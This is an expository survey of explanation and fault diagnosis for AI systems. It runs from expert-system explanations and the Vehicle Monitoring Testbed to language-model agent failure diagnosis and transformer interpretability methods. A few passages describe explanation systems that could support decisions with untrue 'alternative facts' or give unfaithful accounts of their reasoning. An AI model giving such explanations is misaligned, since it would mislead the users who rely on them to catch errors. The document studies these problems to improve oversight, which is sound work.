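Chandrasekaran compares a concocted explanation to a mathematical proof, which can persuade without showing how anyone discovered the theorem. This is a strong defence of reconstruction in mathematics, where a reader can check each step of a proof and no omitted fact can overturn a valid one. The defence is weaker for a diagnosis, because a fact that the argument omits may point to another disease.

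*(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* describes *minimally monotonic explanations*, which address part of this difficulty. An agent explains a decision by correcting the user's picture of the situation. It looks for the smallest set of corrections that makes the decision appear right and ensures that no further explanation could make it appear wrong. This rules out an argument that works only because it omits inconvenient facts.

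The method normally uses only what the agent believes to be true. If a designer drops that restriction, the agent can support its decision with untrue claims, which the paper calls "alternative facts". Even with the restriction, the corrections show why the decision is right given the facts, but not necessarily how the agent made it. A completely true explanation may therefore not be faithful to the agent's reasoning.

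In Chandrasekaran's medical example, a program concludes that a patient has cholestasis, a reduced flow of bile. Its evidence is a high level of bilirubin in the blood, jaundice, and X-rays that suggest a blockage. Different combinations of findings could support the same conclusion, so the program needs a trace of its reasoning to show which combination it used.

Suppose the program relied on the bilirubin blood test, but a separate explanation system rates the X-rays as stronger evidence and cites those. If the laboratory later discovers that its bilirubin tests were faulty, a doctor reading the explanation would have no reason to recheck this case. The diagnosis may still be correct, since the X-rays support it. But the program reached it from bad data, and it may have done the same for other patients whose X-rays showed nothing abnormal.

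How much freedom the explanation system has also matters. If it solves the problem without being told the first program's answer and reaches the same one, that is some evidence that the answer is right, though less if both use the same faulty data. If it starts from the answer and searches for support, it may find support for a wrong answer too. A designer could test this by giving it wrong conclusions. If readers found its arguments for these as convincing as its arguments for correct ones, the explanations would not help them catch the program's mistakes.

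Fennel and Johannes propose a compromise in which an explanation need not reproduce the whole reasoning process, but should give at least a feeling for the structure of the problem and the kind of search the program used. For Hearsay-II's sentence, that would mean telling the user that the program worked outwards from several promising places. This would correct the false impression of a left-to-right search, though it would not identify which module supplied a particular word.

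### Different users, different explanations

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that not every explanation should be judged by an engineer's needs. Southwick faults MYCIN for giving every user the same explanation, when a novice and the system's designer need different ones. Fennel and Johannes describe an engineer who uses an expert system every day and later has to defend its decisions at a formal review. The explanations that were enough for her daily work will not be enough for the wider audience.

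This reply is right about length, vocabulary and detail. One way to allow for such differences is to represent a user's understanding of a task as a simplified version of the planning program's model, as Sreedharan, Madhusoodanan and colleagues do in *Plan Explanation Through Search in an Abstract Model Space*. An explanation for a novice can then differ from one for an expert while both refer to the same underlying model.

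The need to fit an explanation to its user is a better reason for changing the amount of detail than for changing the evidence. Chandrasekaran separates the content of an explanation from the problem of fitting it to the user, and regards the content as central. On that view, a program can first establish what it did and then adjust the detail for each person. The doctor may get a sentence about the blood test and the designer a list of rules, but neither is told that the X-rays were the reason if the program never used them.

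Some users want an argument that the program never made. A student may learn more from a clean derivation of the diagnosis than from an accurate record of a clumsy search. A doctor who only wants to know whether the patient has cholestasis should see the X-rays even if the program didn't rely on them. A system could show the new argument beside the record of the run, as long as it labelled the argument as a case for the conclusion.

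Southwick proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets the user act on the conclusion or refute it. He warns that some explanations make people happy with a conclusion without helping them challenge it. The doctor could challenge the diagnosis by looking at the X-rays again, but she could challenge the program's reasoning only if she knew it had used the blood test.

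## How was a missing conclusion traced to its cause?

Support links, ratings and explanations all start from something the program produced, so they help little when the right answer never appears. If Hearsay-II had run out of time before it found the word "any", the blackboard would have had no entry for it and no links to follow. To find the cause, an engineer would have to work out what the program should have done and then look for the point where it stopped doing that.

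*Meta-Level Control Through Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Hudlicka and Lesser, 1984) describes a way to automate this search for the Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a blackboard system at the University of Massachusetts that used acoustic sensors to identify the vehicles that had crossed an area and map their paths. Its entries progressed from signals to groups of signals, then to vehicle positions, and finally to vehicle tracks.

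Whenever the testbed wrote an entry, it also wrote *goals*, which described larger entries it could now try to build. For example, a track through locations 1 to 4 led to a goal for a track that also included location 5. An unmet goal is therefore a record of a missing conclusion. The goal and the entry together triggered an activation, and the scheduler ran the highest-rated activation first, as in Hearsay-II.

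Hudlicka and Lesser wanted the testbed to correct its own settings, such as how much weight to give each sensor. Designers usually choose settings to suit typical tasks, so they can be wrong for an unusual one. The plan was for a detector to detect problems, a diagnosis module to find the cause, and a replanner to change the settings. Hudlicka and Lesser use "fault" broadly, to mean an unsuitable setting as well as broken equipment.

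### Noticing that something is missing

A program that misses an answer usually carries on with other work instead of crashing. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes a similar point about language-model agents, which can fail silently where a traditional program would report an error. The detector can't compare the testbed's results with the right answer, because nobody knows it. Engineers of fault-tolerant hardware often run several copies of a system and take a vote among their outputs, but this is expensive, and copies with the same unsuitable settings would probably make the same mistake.

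Hudlicka and Lesser (1984), in *Design of a Knowledge-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis System*, propose checking expectations that don't depend on the answer:

- The program's confidence in its results should rise, and it should account for more of its data as time goes on.
- Vehicles should move and turn only within certain limits.
- A processor should not be idle if a rough survey found plenty of data in its area.
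- The program should meet its goals within a reasonable time.

An engineer can attach a counter and a threshold to any of these. For instance, the detector might allow up to 50 percent of the messages from another processor to be rejected before it starts a diagnosis. Watching the detailed steps catches a fault before it spreads, but takes more work than watching the overall results because there are more steps to watch.

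The detector passes on a symptom, which is an object and a state it should have reached. In the main example, the object is the goal of extending the track to location 5, and the state is "satisfied".

### A model of what should happen

The diagnosis module has a causal model of how the testbed behaves when it works correctly. The model is a graph of states, such as "this entry exists" or "this activation has run", with arrows from causes to effects. Each state has a test that the module can apply to the testbed's data. If several arrows lead to a state, the model specifies whether all the causes are necessary or any one is enough.

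The model can also describe objects that don't exist. If a track through locations 1 to 5 is missing, the module uses the track's properties to calculate what the track should have come from, either a shorter track or the separate vehicle positions, and then searches the blackboard for those. The calculations work in both directions, so the module can also start from a lower-level entry and work out what should have followed.

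The model groups its states into *clusters* at different levels of detail. One cluster covers only the entries that lead to an answer. A more detailed one covers the goals and activations that come between two entries, and another covers what must be true before an activation can run. The module starts with the least detailed cluster and looks for a true state followed by a false one. It then opens the cluster that describes what happens between them, and continues this way until it reaches a *primitive* state, which the model doesn't break down further. If a primitive state is false, the module reports it as a fault.

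The module reasons about the model in four ways.

| Kind of reasoning | What it works out |
|---|---|
| Backward causal tracing | Where the expected chain of events stopped |
| Comparative reasoning | Why one object reached a state and another did not |
| Unknown value derivation | What value would fit the neighbouring states, if the database doesn't contain it |
| Resolving inconsistencies | Which of two conflicting objects behaves more like an ideal one |

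### Why the track stopped at location 4

A vehicle passes eight locations from left to right, and sensor A detects it at all eight. Sensor B covers the right-hand part of the area, including locations 5 to 8. The testbed's settings give B's data more weight there because B is supposed to be more reliable. But B is broken, so it misses the vehicle and produces short bursts of noise.

The testbed builds a track through locations 1 to 4 from A's strong data. A's data for location 5 has a low rating, so the activation that would extend the track does too. The noise and the activations it triggers have high ratings, so those activations keep running first, and the testbed spends its time joining bits of noise into short, useless tracks.

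After a while, the detector finds that the goal of reaching location 5 has a high rating but is still unmet. The diagnosis module traces backwards from that goal.

| Cluster | State | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | The goal is satisfied | No |
| Answers | A track through locations 1 to 5 exists | No |
| Answers | A track through locations 1 to 4 exists | Yes |
| Scheduling | An activation to add location 5 is in the queue | Yes |
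| Scheduling | That activation runs | No |
| Execution | It has the highest rating in the queue | No |

The testbed had therefore recognised the right action and queued it, but the action never reached the front.

The module now switches to comparative reasoning. It compares the activation for location 5 with the highest-rated activation in the queue, which came from B's noise, and works out how each got its rating. The activation for location 5 is rated lower because its data is rated lower. The module traces that difference back through the vehicle positions and groups of signals to the original signals.

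A signal's rating depends on what each sensor detected, so the module compares the readings behind the two activations.

| Reading behind the track extension | Reading behind the noise activation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A detected the vehicle | B produced noise | Lower |
| A detected the vehicle | A detected nothing | Higher |
| B detected nothing | A detected nothing | Equal |
| B detected nothing | B produced noise | Lower |

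To explain a low rating, the module follows only the two lower readings. A's reading could be low because the sensor has little weight, the signal was weak, or both. The module finds that A's weight is lower than B's. This is a primitive state, so the module reports it as one cause.

It still has to find out how strong the real signal was, which the testbed's database doesn't record. It tries to derive the strength from the sensors' weights and readings, but A's reading implies a weak signal and B's implies none.

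To decide between them, the module compares both sensors with an ideal sensor, whose data should fit together. All of A's data fits one track, while B's never forms a track longer than two locations, so the module identifies B as faulty. The missing track therefore has two causes, the fault in B and the low weight on A.

No knowledge source made an error here. The one that extends tracks was ready to take the right action, and the scheduler correctly chose whichever action had the highest rating.

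The diagnosis doesn't show how much each cause mattered. If B had worked, its large weight would have helped the vehicle's signals, and the testbed would probably have extended the track despite A's low weight. Raising A's weight might also have been enough, although the noise would still have competed for time. An engineer could test this by making each repair separately and rerunning the program on the same data.

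### Comparing a missing result with the rival that won

In 1984, the diagnosis module could not yet carry out this whole example. Hudlická and Lesser had implemented the basic model and the mechanism for passing values through it, but they were still adding comparative reasoning. *Modeling and Diagnosing Problem-Solving System Behavior* (Hudlická and Lesser, 1987) reports that they had implemented the module and that it identified faults. The paper also describes techniques for handling the large amount of data that the module has to search. In a history of their laboratory, Lesser and Corkill list this work among its main contributions to blackboard systems.

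Comparative reasoning was necessary because a backward trace can go no further than finding that an activation did not have the highest rating. Whether a rating is high enough depends on the other ratings in the queue, which the activation's own history doesn't include. A rating of 20 is enough if everything else is rated 10, but a rating of 80 is too low if something else is always rated 90.

The 1987 article presents comparison as a solution for cases like this, where there is no absolute standard of correct behaviour. The module instead uses an object that did reach the desired state as its standard. Comparing the two also shortens the search, because anything that raised or lowered both ratings equally can't explain the difference between them.

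The same method would help explain why MOW missed words in Hearsay-II. An engineer could compare "any" with the lowest-rated word that MOW posted for the same stretch of sound. If WIZARD had scored "any" slightly below that word, the quota would be the likely cause. If MOW had never sent "any" to WIZARD, she should look at the syllables instead.

The winning rival shows what it takes to be chosen, but it may be wrong. In the testbed, the winner was noise. The comparison correctly showed that A's data needed more weight to compete with it, but didn't show that the winner was noise. To detect that, the module needed a description of a working sensor. Even with that description, the test could fail, because a working sensor might produce only short tracks if several vehicles each crossed a corner of its area.

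The explanation can also depend on which rival activation is compared with the missing action. Here, all the activations that delayed the track extension came from the same broken sensor, so comparing it with any of them would have led to the same explanation. In another run, one rival might be chosen because of its data and the next because the program favours a certain knowledge source. Comparing the missing action with only the top rival would then explain only part of the delay.

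### When two parts of the system disagree

Hudlicka and Lesser work through another missing result in their design paper. This version of the testbed has two processors, each with its own blackboard and sensor. Processor 1 has a vehicle's track for times 1 to 3 and requests the vehicle's position at time 4 from processor 2. Processor 2 has a track for times 4 to 6 and sends it. The message arrives, but processor 1 ignores it because its settings wrongly exclude messages about processor 2's area.

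The backward trace finds that processor 1 sent the goal but never added a reply to its blackboard. The more detailed cluster shows that the goal lies outside the area for which processor 1 accepts messages. This is a primitive state, so the module reports that area as the fault. It then checks whether the same fault explains other waiting symptoms, which can save several diagnoses.

However, the trace shows only that the goal and the accepted area don't match. Perhaps the area was right and processor 1 should never have sent a request about that location. Hudlicka and Lesser acknowledge this problem. To resolve it, the module would need information about which processor can sense the location and whether the request was reasonable. A model of correct behaviour can therefore reveal a mismatch without showing which part of the system to correct.

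### Correct behaviour or a catalogue of faults?

Hudlicka and Lesser could have given the module a list of known symptoms and their causes, which they call a malfunction model. Diagnosis would then be very fast, because the module would only have to look up the symptom. This approach suits a simple system or one whose inner workings nobody understands.

Their main objection is that no list can include every way a complex system might fail. Faults can also combine, as the broken sensor and the low weight did, and there are soon too many combinations to list. They give the example of a satellite. Engineers can't test it for long enough to see every malfunction, and conditions in space may differ from those in the test. But the engineers designed the satellite, so they can describe how it should work.

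Other researchers reached the same view about diagnosing machines. *Model-based Problem Solving* (Struss, 2008) describes model-based systems as a response to the limits of expert systems that relied on rules drawn from experience. De Koning (2000) explains that model-based diagnosis needs no catalogue of bugs because it compares what a device does with what a model predicts.

The module is slow because it has to trace the whole chain again each time a symptom appears, even if the symptom has only one possible cause. Hudlicka and Lesser suggest starting with a model of correct behaviour and gradually building a list of the faults the module finds. The program could try the list first and return to the model when the list has no match. They compare this to the way experienced doctors work.

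A larger drawback is that someone has to specify how the system should behave. This was possible for the testbed because people had designed its steps, but Hudlicka and Lesser still modelled only some of its possible behaviour. Their model also left out the reasons for each step. For example, it represented that an entry leads to a goal, but not the goal's purpose or the assumptions about vehicle speeds behind it. They expected a deeper model to catch subtler errors, such as satisfying the same goal twice.

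### Generating the specification automatically

Developers of language-model agents now face the same choice. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests 22 agent configurations on 10 benchmarks and produces 536 descriptions of failure modes from 1,244 explained failures. That is about one description for every two or three failures, which suggests that a detailed catalogue would keep growing. A broader catalogue can be shorter, but its categories are less informative. For example, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists "premature termination" as a failure mode. The label fits any agent that stops too early, so a developer still has to find out why it stopped.

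*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches. The researchers collected 170 failed runs, and human annotators marked the decisive step in each, which the paper defines as the first failure from which the agent did not recover. A language model judge then tried to find that step.

In one version of the test, the judge had a checklist of yes-or-no questions based on nine categories of failure. In another, it had a list of violated constraints. A language model wrote the constraints for each run from the descriptions of the agent's tools, the record of the run so far and any official policy for the task. For instance, if an agent reported that a shop had 11 kinds of T-shirt, a constraint might require that number to match the shop's product data. The table below shows how often the judge chose exactly the right step.

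| Set of runs | Number of runs | Judge alone | With checklist | With violations | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail tasks | 39 | 29.9% | 30.8% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| Cloud incidents | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| Web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 35.6% |
| Mixed tasks | 45 | 51.9% | 55.6% | 61.5% | 61.5% |

The violations helped most on the retail and mixed tasks. On the retail tasks, they led to five more correct runs out of 39 than the judge alone, while the checklist made almost no difference. The checklist did best on the cloud incidents, but it beat the judge alone there by only one run. Those runs were also short, typically three steps, so there were few wrong steps to choose.

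Generating constraints automatically saves people from writing a full specification, but the constraints may be poor. For the results in the table, the model wrote them step by step. When it wrote them all at once from the complete run, the judge's accuracy with violations on the mixed tasks was 47.4 percent, lower than with no constraints, though results varied between repeats and this drop may be due to chance. Even this cheaper method cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

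A real violation can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In one of the web and file tasks, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on that belief. The diagnosis focused on step 51, where a safety filter blocked the agent, and the judge blamed the filter. The list of violations was chronological but did not link causes to effects. Hudlicka and Lesser's model had such links, so their module could trace a late symptom back to an earlier fault.

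## Can contributions be read off a transformer's residual stream?

Hudlicka and Lesser could describe how their testbed should behave because people had designed its steps. In a language model, training rather than a designer sets the numbers in the attention heads and MLPs, and researchers then have to work out what each component does. Their one advantage over Hearsay-II's engineers is that every component contributes to the output by addition.

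*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of learned numbers. It writes by multiplying its result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in a small model and can be tens of thousands wide in a large one, while an attention head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without affecting each other. What a component writes stays in the stream unless another component removes it.

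### The stream beside a blackboard

The closest published comparisons are between the residual stream and other kinds of workspace. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the stream as a shared memory and likens a small part of its contents to the brain's global workspace. In global workspace theory, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) trace to Bernard Baars's 1988 work, specialised processors share information by posting it where many others can use it. *The Residual Stream*, a teaching text, compares the heads and MLPs to a team working at a whiteboard. The comparison with Hearsay-II in this table is also an analogy.

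| | Hearsay-II's blackboard | A transformer's residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Knowledge sources | Attention heads and MLPs |
| What they write | Separate entries with a level, a time span and a rating | Vectors that go into a running total |
| How much they share | One blackboard for the whole recording | One vector per token position, with heads carrying information between positions |
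| Record of the author | No standard field | None in the stream, but an engineer can save each component's output |
| Record of the evidence | Support links | None |
| What decides who acts | A scheduler | A fixed order, with each component running once per position |
| Removing old content | Modules can change entries or switch them off | A later component can add the opposite vector |

### From a sum to a score for each component

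After the last layer, the stream at the position where the model predicts the next token is

h = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Here e is the token's starting vector, called its embedding, and each c is what one head or MLP wrote at that position. Every token t in the vocabulary also has a learned vector u(t), which the model uses to score it. Without any further steps, the score, or *logit*, would be the dot product of u(t) and h, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

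logit(t) = u(t)·e + u(t)·c₁ + u(t)·c₂ + … + u(t)·cₙ

Each component's term is its *direct logit attribution*. A related method, the *logit lens*, applies the same scoring vectors to the whole stream partway through the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the lens indicates where an answer becomes visible, while direct logit attribution indicates which components are writing it.

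*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) derives the sum in this simple form, ignoring normalisation. But most models normalise the stream before scoring tokens. They divide it by a number s that measures how large its values are, and multiply each value by a learned weight from a vector γ. (Some also subtract the average value, which splits between the components in the same way.) *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) handles this by treating s as fixed at the value it had in the actual run. The score of component i for token t is then

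u(t)·(γ ⊙ cᵢ) / s

where ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number without adding up the results. These scores still add up to the logit the model computed, apart from any constant in the normalisation. The approximation is to treat s as a constant when it depends on what every component wrote.

In an invented example, a model has to choose between "Paris" and "Rome". Its residual stream is two numbers wide. The first number counts towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome".

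| | Writes | Effect on the lead of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Head A | (3, 1) | +2 |
| MLP B | (1, −1) | +2 |
| Head C | (−1, 2) | −3 |
| Final stream | (4, 3) | +1 |

The lead is the useful quantity because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities. Suppose normalisation divides the stream by its length, which is √(4² + 3²) = 5. The logits are then 0.8 and 0.6, and "Paris" leads by 0.2. Dividing the three components' effects by 5 gives +0.4, +0.4 and −0.6, which also add up to 0.2.

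Because s is held fixed, using these scores to predict what would happen without a component can give the wrong answer. Removing A leaves a stream of (1, 2), whose length is about 2.24, so "Paris" falls 0.45 behind. Subtracting A's +0.4 while keeping s fixed would put it only 0.2 behind.

The problem is clearer when a component only makes the stream longer. If a fourth component, D, adds (4, 3), the stream becomes (8, 6) and its length becomes 10. The logits are still 0.8 and 0.6, but D's direct score for "Paris" is 4 / 10 = 0.4, half the total. *READ* (2026) identifies this error in a video model, where 32 to 44 percent of the direction used for scoring responded only to the stream's length. The proposed correction follows the stream as each block of layers changes it and averages the logit's sensitivity over that path. This assigns no score to a change in length alone.

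### Better than a pooled rating

A transformer's final residual stream, like a credibility rating in Hearsay-II, does not show what each component contributed. For example, infinitely many sets of vectors add up to (4, 3). But an engineer can run the transformer again on the same text, save each component's output, and check that the outputs add up to the final stream. RPOL's ad hoc rules for combining ratings allowed no such check. The outputs are also all in the same unit, so nobody has to calibrate the components against one another, whereas HWIM's designers had to calibrate their knowledge sources.

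This makes authorship much easier to establish than in Hearsay-II, and it can lead to specific findings about what a component does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) applies direct logit attribution to a model that fills in a puzzle made of rows and columns of digits. One attention head lowered a digit's logit in columns where the digit already appeared. Averaged over many examples, the difference was about 1.4 logits in the columns that the head specialised in, compared with about 0.2 in the other direction in a control region. The averaging matters because it shows that the head's score changes with the state of the puzzle.

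But the sum doesn't show whether the contributions are independent. If two heads copy the same word from earlier in the text, each gets credit for what it adds to the logit, although both rely on the same piece of evidence.

### When a later component erases an earlier one

Suppose a writer, W, adds (2, 0) to the stream early on, and an eraser, E, later adds (−2, 0). The final stream is still (4, 3). Measured by the lead before normalisation, W scores +2, the same as A and B, and E scores −2. On these scores, W looks like one of the main reasons for "Paris" and E like one of the main obstacles.

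Whether W made any difference depends on how the other components respond to it.

| How the components behave | Score of W | Lead with W | Lead without W |
|---|---|---|---|
| E reads what W wrote and cancels it | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| E adds (−2, 0) whatever W does | +2 | 1 | −1 |
| E cancels what W wrote, but C has already read it and would otherwise have written nothing | +2 | 1 | 4 |

In the last row, W actually reduces the lead of "Paris" by 3 because it causes C to act, so its direct score has the wrong sign. The sum is correct in all three rows, but each direct score leaves out what later components do in response to the write.

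Elhage and colleagues had already seen hints of erasure, which they called memory management. Some MLP neurons, for example, wrote nearly the opposite of what they read. The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are component outputs to store, so erasing used information could make room for more.

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of later attention heads removing most of an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a residual stream 512 numbers wide. The paper measures how much of a component's output b is present in a stream a with the *projection ratio*, a·b / (b·b), which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing remains in that direction. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads ran, then dropped to 0.12. Six of that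 layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output, and together they removed about 91 percent of it in a typical case.

To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers hid L0H2's output from the part of each head that determines what the head copies. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on reading what L0H2 had written. This case is therefore closest to the first row of the table, although other components could have used L0H2's output before these heads erased it.

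The scores were misleading, as expected. When L0H2 appeared to contribute more to the gap between the model's top two tokens, the erasing heads tended to contribute more in the opposite direction (correlation −0.70). On average, they cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's score.

Janiak and colleagues also wrote prompts to exploit the problem. One ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted "bottom". Direct logit attribution credited L0H2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". But when the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text and left the rest of the run alone, its score hardly changed, while the same test strongly affected the other high-scoring heads. L0H2 was therefore not using the sentence to work out the answer. The test doesn't by itself rule out a constant push towards "bottom", which would still count as a contribution if nothing cancelled it, but the erasure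 results make that push look largely illusory.

The experiment covered one head in one small model. The researchers recommend averaging scores over prompts with different correct answers, which helps expose a head that always pushes towards the same words. They also recommend changing components' activations and observing the effects.

### Do larger models cancel as much?

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured cancellation in 18 models, 12 of which were trained by other people and range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. It splits components more finely, into single MLP neurons and single attention-head channels. For a typical prediction, the contributions against the chosen token added up to seven times the net contribution in its favour.

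Because the effects cancel so much, a component's share of the credit depends on whether its effect is divided by the net effect or by the total size of the effects, ignoring sign. In the invented example, the effects of A, B, C, W and E on the lead are +2, +2, −3, +2 and −2. They add up to 1, but their sizes add up to 11, so A's +2 is 200 percent of the net effect or 18 percent of the total size. In the main model that Oskin trained, 53 components were enough to reach 90 percent of the net contribution to a typical prediction. Reaching 90 percent of the total size took 23,971 components, about half of those in the model.

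Oskin doesn't interpret the opposing contributions as a rival answer. Much of what a layer adds seems to be routine upkeep, because a fixed linear formula, applied to the incoming stream regardless of the next token, accounted for about 74 percent of what a layer added in the main model. That figure compares lengths; in squared lengths, the usual statistical measure of variation explained, it is about 55 percent. This makes the smaller count more reasonable, but it doesn't show how much of the cancellation is erasure like that found in GELU-4L, where particular heads removed one head's output.

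Oskin's results show that early writes are the least likely to last. Writes made before the second layer kept only about 10% of their direction by the time the model scored the tokens, compared with up to 80% for writes made in the last third of the model. Direct scores are therefore a poor measure of what early components contribute.

Direct scores should come closer to the full effect of late components than of early ones. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that layers in the second half of a model mainly refine the output and have little influence on what later layers compute. However, comparing early and late components by their direct scores favours the late ones. In Oskin's main model, the second half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the first half, but removing its 16 highest-scoring components changed 32 percent of predictions, compared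 with 29 percent for the top 16 in the first half.

A designer could instead build a model that keeps its working notes apart from its conclusions. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes *Ledger Residuals*, which split the stream into a scratchpad, where components can write and erase, and a ledger, where they can only append. By the end of training, the model reads its answer from the ledger alone, so erased notes would receive no direct credit. But the ledger would not show which notes had led to an entry, and a later entry could presumably still offset an earlier one.

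### Can an engineer rebuild the missing links?

Direct logit attribution stops after one step, unlike a chain of support links. It can show that MLP B raised the logit of "Paris", but not what B had read from the residual stream.

An engineer can partly trace an attention head's output. The output is a weighted sum of information from different token positions, so the head's score can be split by position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies* does this to compare how much two parts of the input contribute to the next token. The result resembles a support link to a place in the text. It doesn't identify the module responsible, because the stream at that position is already a sum of many components' outputs, some of which may have come from earlier positions.

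The split also leaves out why the head drew on that position. Elhage and colleagues point out that a head determines where to look separately from what to copy, so a component that helps direct the head's attention to the right word may get no credit for the copied information. Hearsay-II's support tree similarly left out WORD-CTL, the control module that set quotas.

The model's weights provide another clue. Multiplying the matrix one component uses to write by the matrix another uses to read gives what Elhage and colleagues call *virtual weights*, which show how strongly the later component can respond to the earlier one. *Talking Heads* found such a connection in practice, with components writing into small subspaces of the stream that later layers read. The choice of subspace worked somewhat like an address. Virtual weights resemble a blackboard system's list of the changes that can trigger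 each knowledge source. They show which connections are possible, but an engineer needs the activations from a particular run to find out which ones it used.

Oskin used activations to trace what drives individual components. About a dozen earlier components accounted for 90 percent of the net input to a typical one, but thousands were needed when the signs of their contributions were ignored. Links like these can be joined into a larger map called an attribution graph. Researchers estimate these links after the run, whereas Hearsay-II's modules recorded theirs as they worked.

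### Why one direction can carry several concepts

A correct list of writes explains little unless someone can tell what each write means. One obstacle is that the stream's individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and get a model that behaves identically. If the stream contains concepts, they correspond to directions, and a direction can involve every number in the stream.

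There may also be more concepts than dimensions. *Superposition* is the idea that a network stores the extra concepts in directions that overlap slightly. A stream two numbers wide has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can hold three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Writing one of them with strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 for each of the others. Wider streams have much less interference. In a stream 512 numbers wide, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.04, so many concepts can share the space as long as only a few are active at once.

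A component can therefore get an attribution score for a token just because its output happens to overlap with that token's direction. L0H2's output pointed partly towards "bottom", "State", "Church" and a double underscore used in Python code. These tokens have no obvious connection, which is consistent with accidental overlap, but Janiak and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The neurons in an MLP are a more natural unit. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream. Neurons can't be rotated freely, as the stream can, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. An engineer can calculate a direct score for every neuron, but the score is more useful if the neuron has a recognisable role.

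For several years, many researchers thought that most neurons did not represent a single understandable concept. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons responded to unrelated inputs. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into more understandable features. An attribution to these features depends on how well the autoencoder represents the original network.

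### Are neurons cleaner than researchers thought?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread much of the evidence for superposition. Cammarata audited neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate sides. About 90 percent of these sides had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Jobs that look unrelated may have a common origin. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

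The percentages are preliminary and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. Oskin's more demanding test found a nameable output for only 48 percent of the components in the main model. That test also covered attention channels and required a component to be among the strongest contributors to at least 20 predictions. Few components in the early layers met this requirement, so the lower figure doesn't mean the rest were doing several unrelated jobs.

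Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output, then tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

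One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to have two unrelated functions judging by its inputs, but judging by its output, its one function is to add "John". An automated description based on when the neuron activates did not mention the name.

These results strengthen the case for using neurons as the modules in an attribution, but they don't restore the missing links or prevent erasure, and they don't cover attention heads or arbitrary directions in the stream. Shone and Dunlap also found that no single neuron was responsible for an answer, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an engineer could make sense of the list.

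The length of the list may become a bigger problem than the meaning of its items. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations from the specialised MLPs of one Qwen model raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the increase in loss within the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

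Oskin's much shorter lists are consistent with this, because they cover the net contribution to one confident prediction, while inneratom-ai counted what a model needs to keep its predictions accurate in general. List length also depends on the unit counted. With the same model and predictions, counting whole attention heads instead of their channels shrank Oskin's typical list from 53 components to 24 and raised attention's share of the credit from 27 to 45 percent.

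## What do interventions inside a transformer add?

Direct logit attribution leaves out how later components respond to what an earlier one writes. Researchers include that response by changing a component's output partway through a run and letting everything after it recompute. This is ablation again, but far easier in a transformer than in Hearsay-II. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has only 144 attention heads, and a run on one sentence takes a fraction of a second.

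### Replacing one head's output

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the other 99.3 percent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits.

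*Activation patching* tests whether that lead depends on a particular head:

1. Run the model on the sentence and note the lead of "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on a similar sentence with three unrelated names and save the head's output.
3. Run the first sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own, and let all later components respond.
4. Measure the lead again.

The change in the lead is the head's *total effect*. If the researcher also holds every other component at its original output, the replacement affects only the final scoring, and the change is the head's *direct effect*. This is close to what direct logit attribution estimates.

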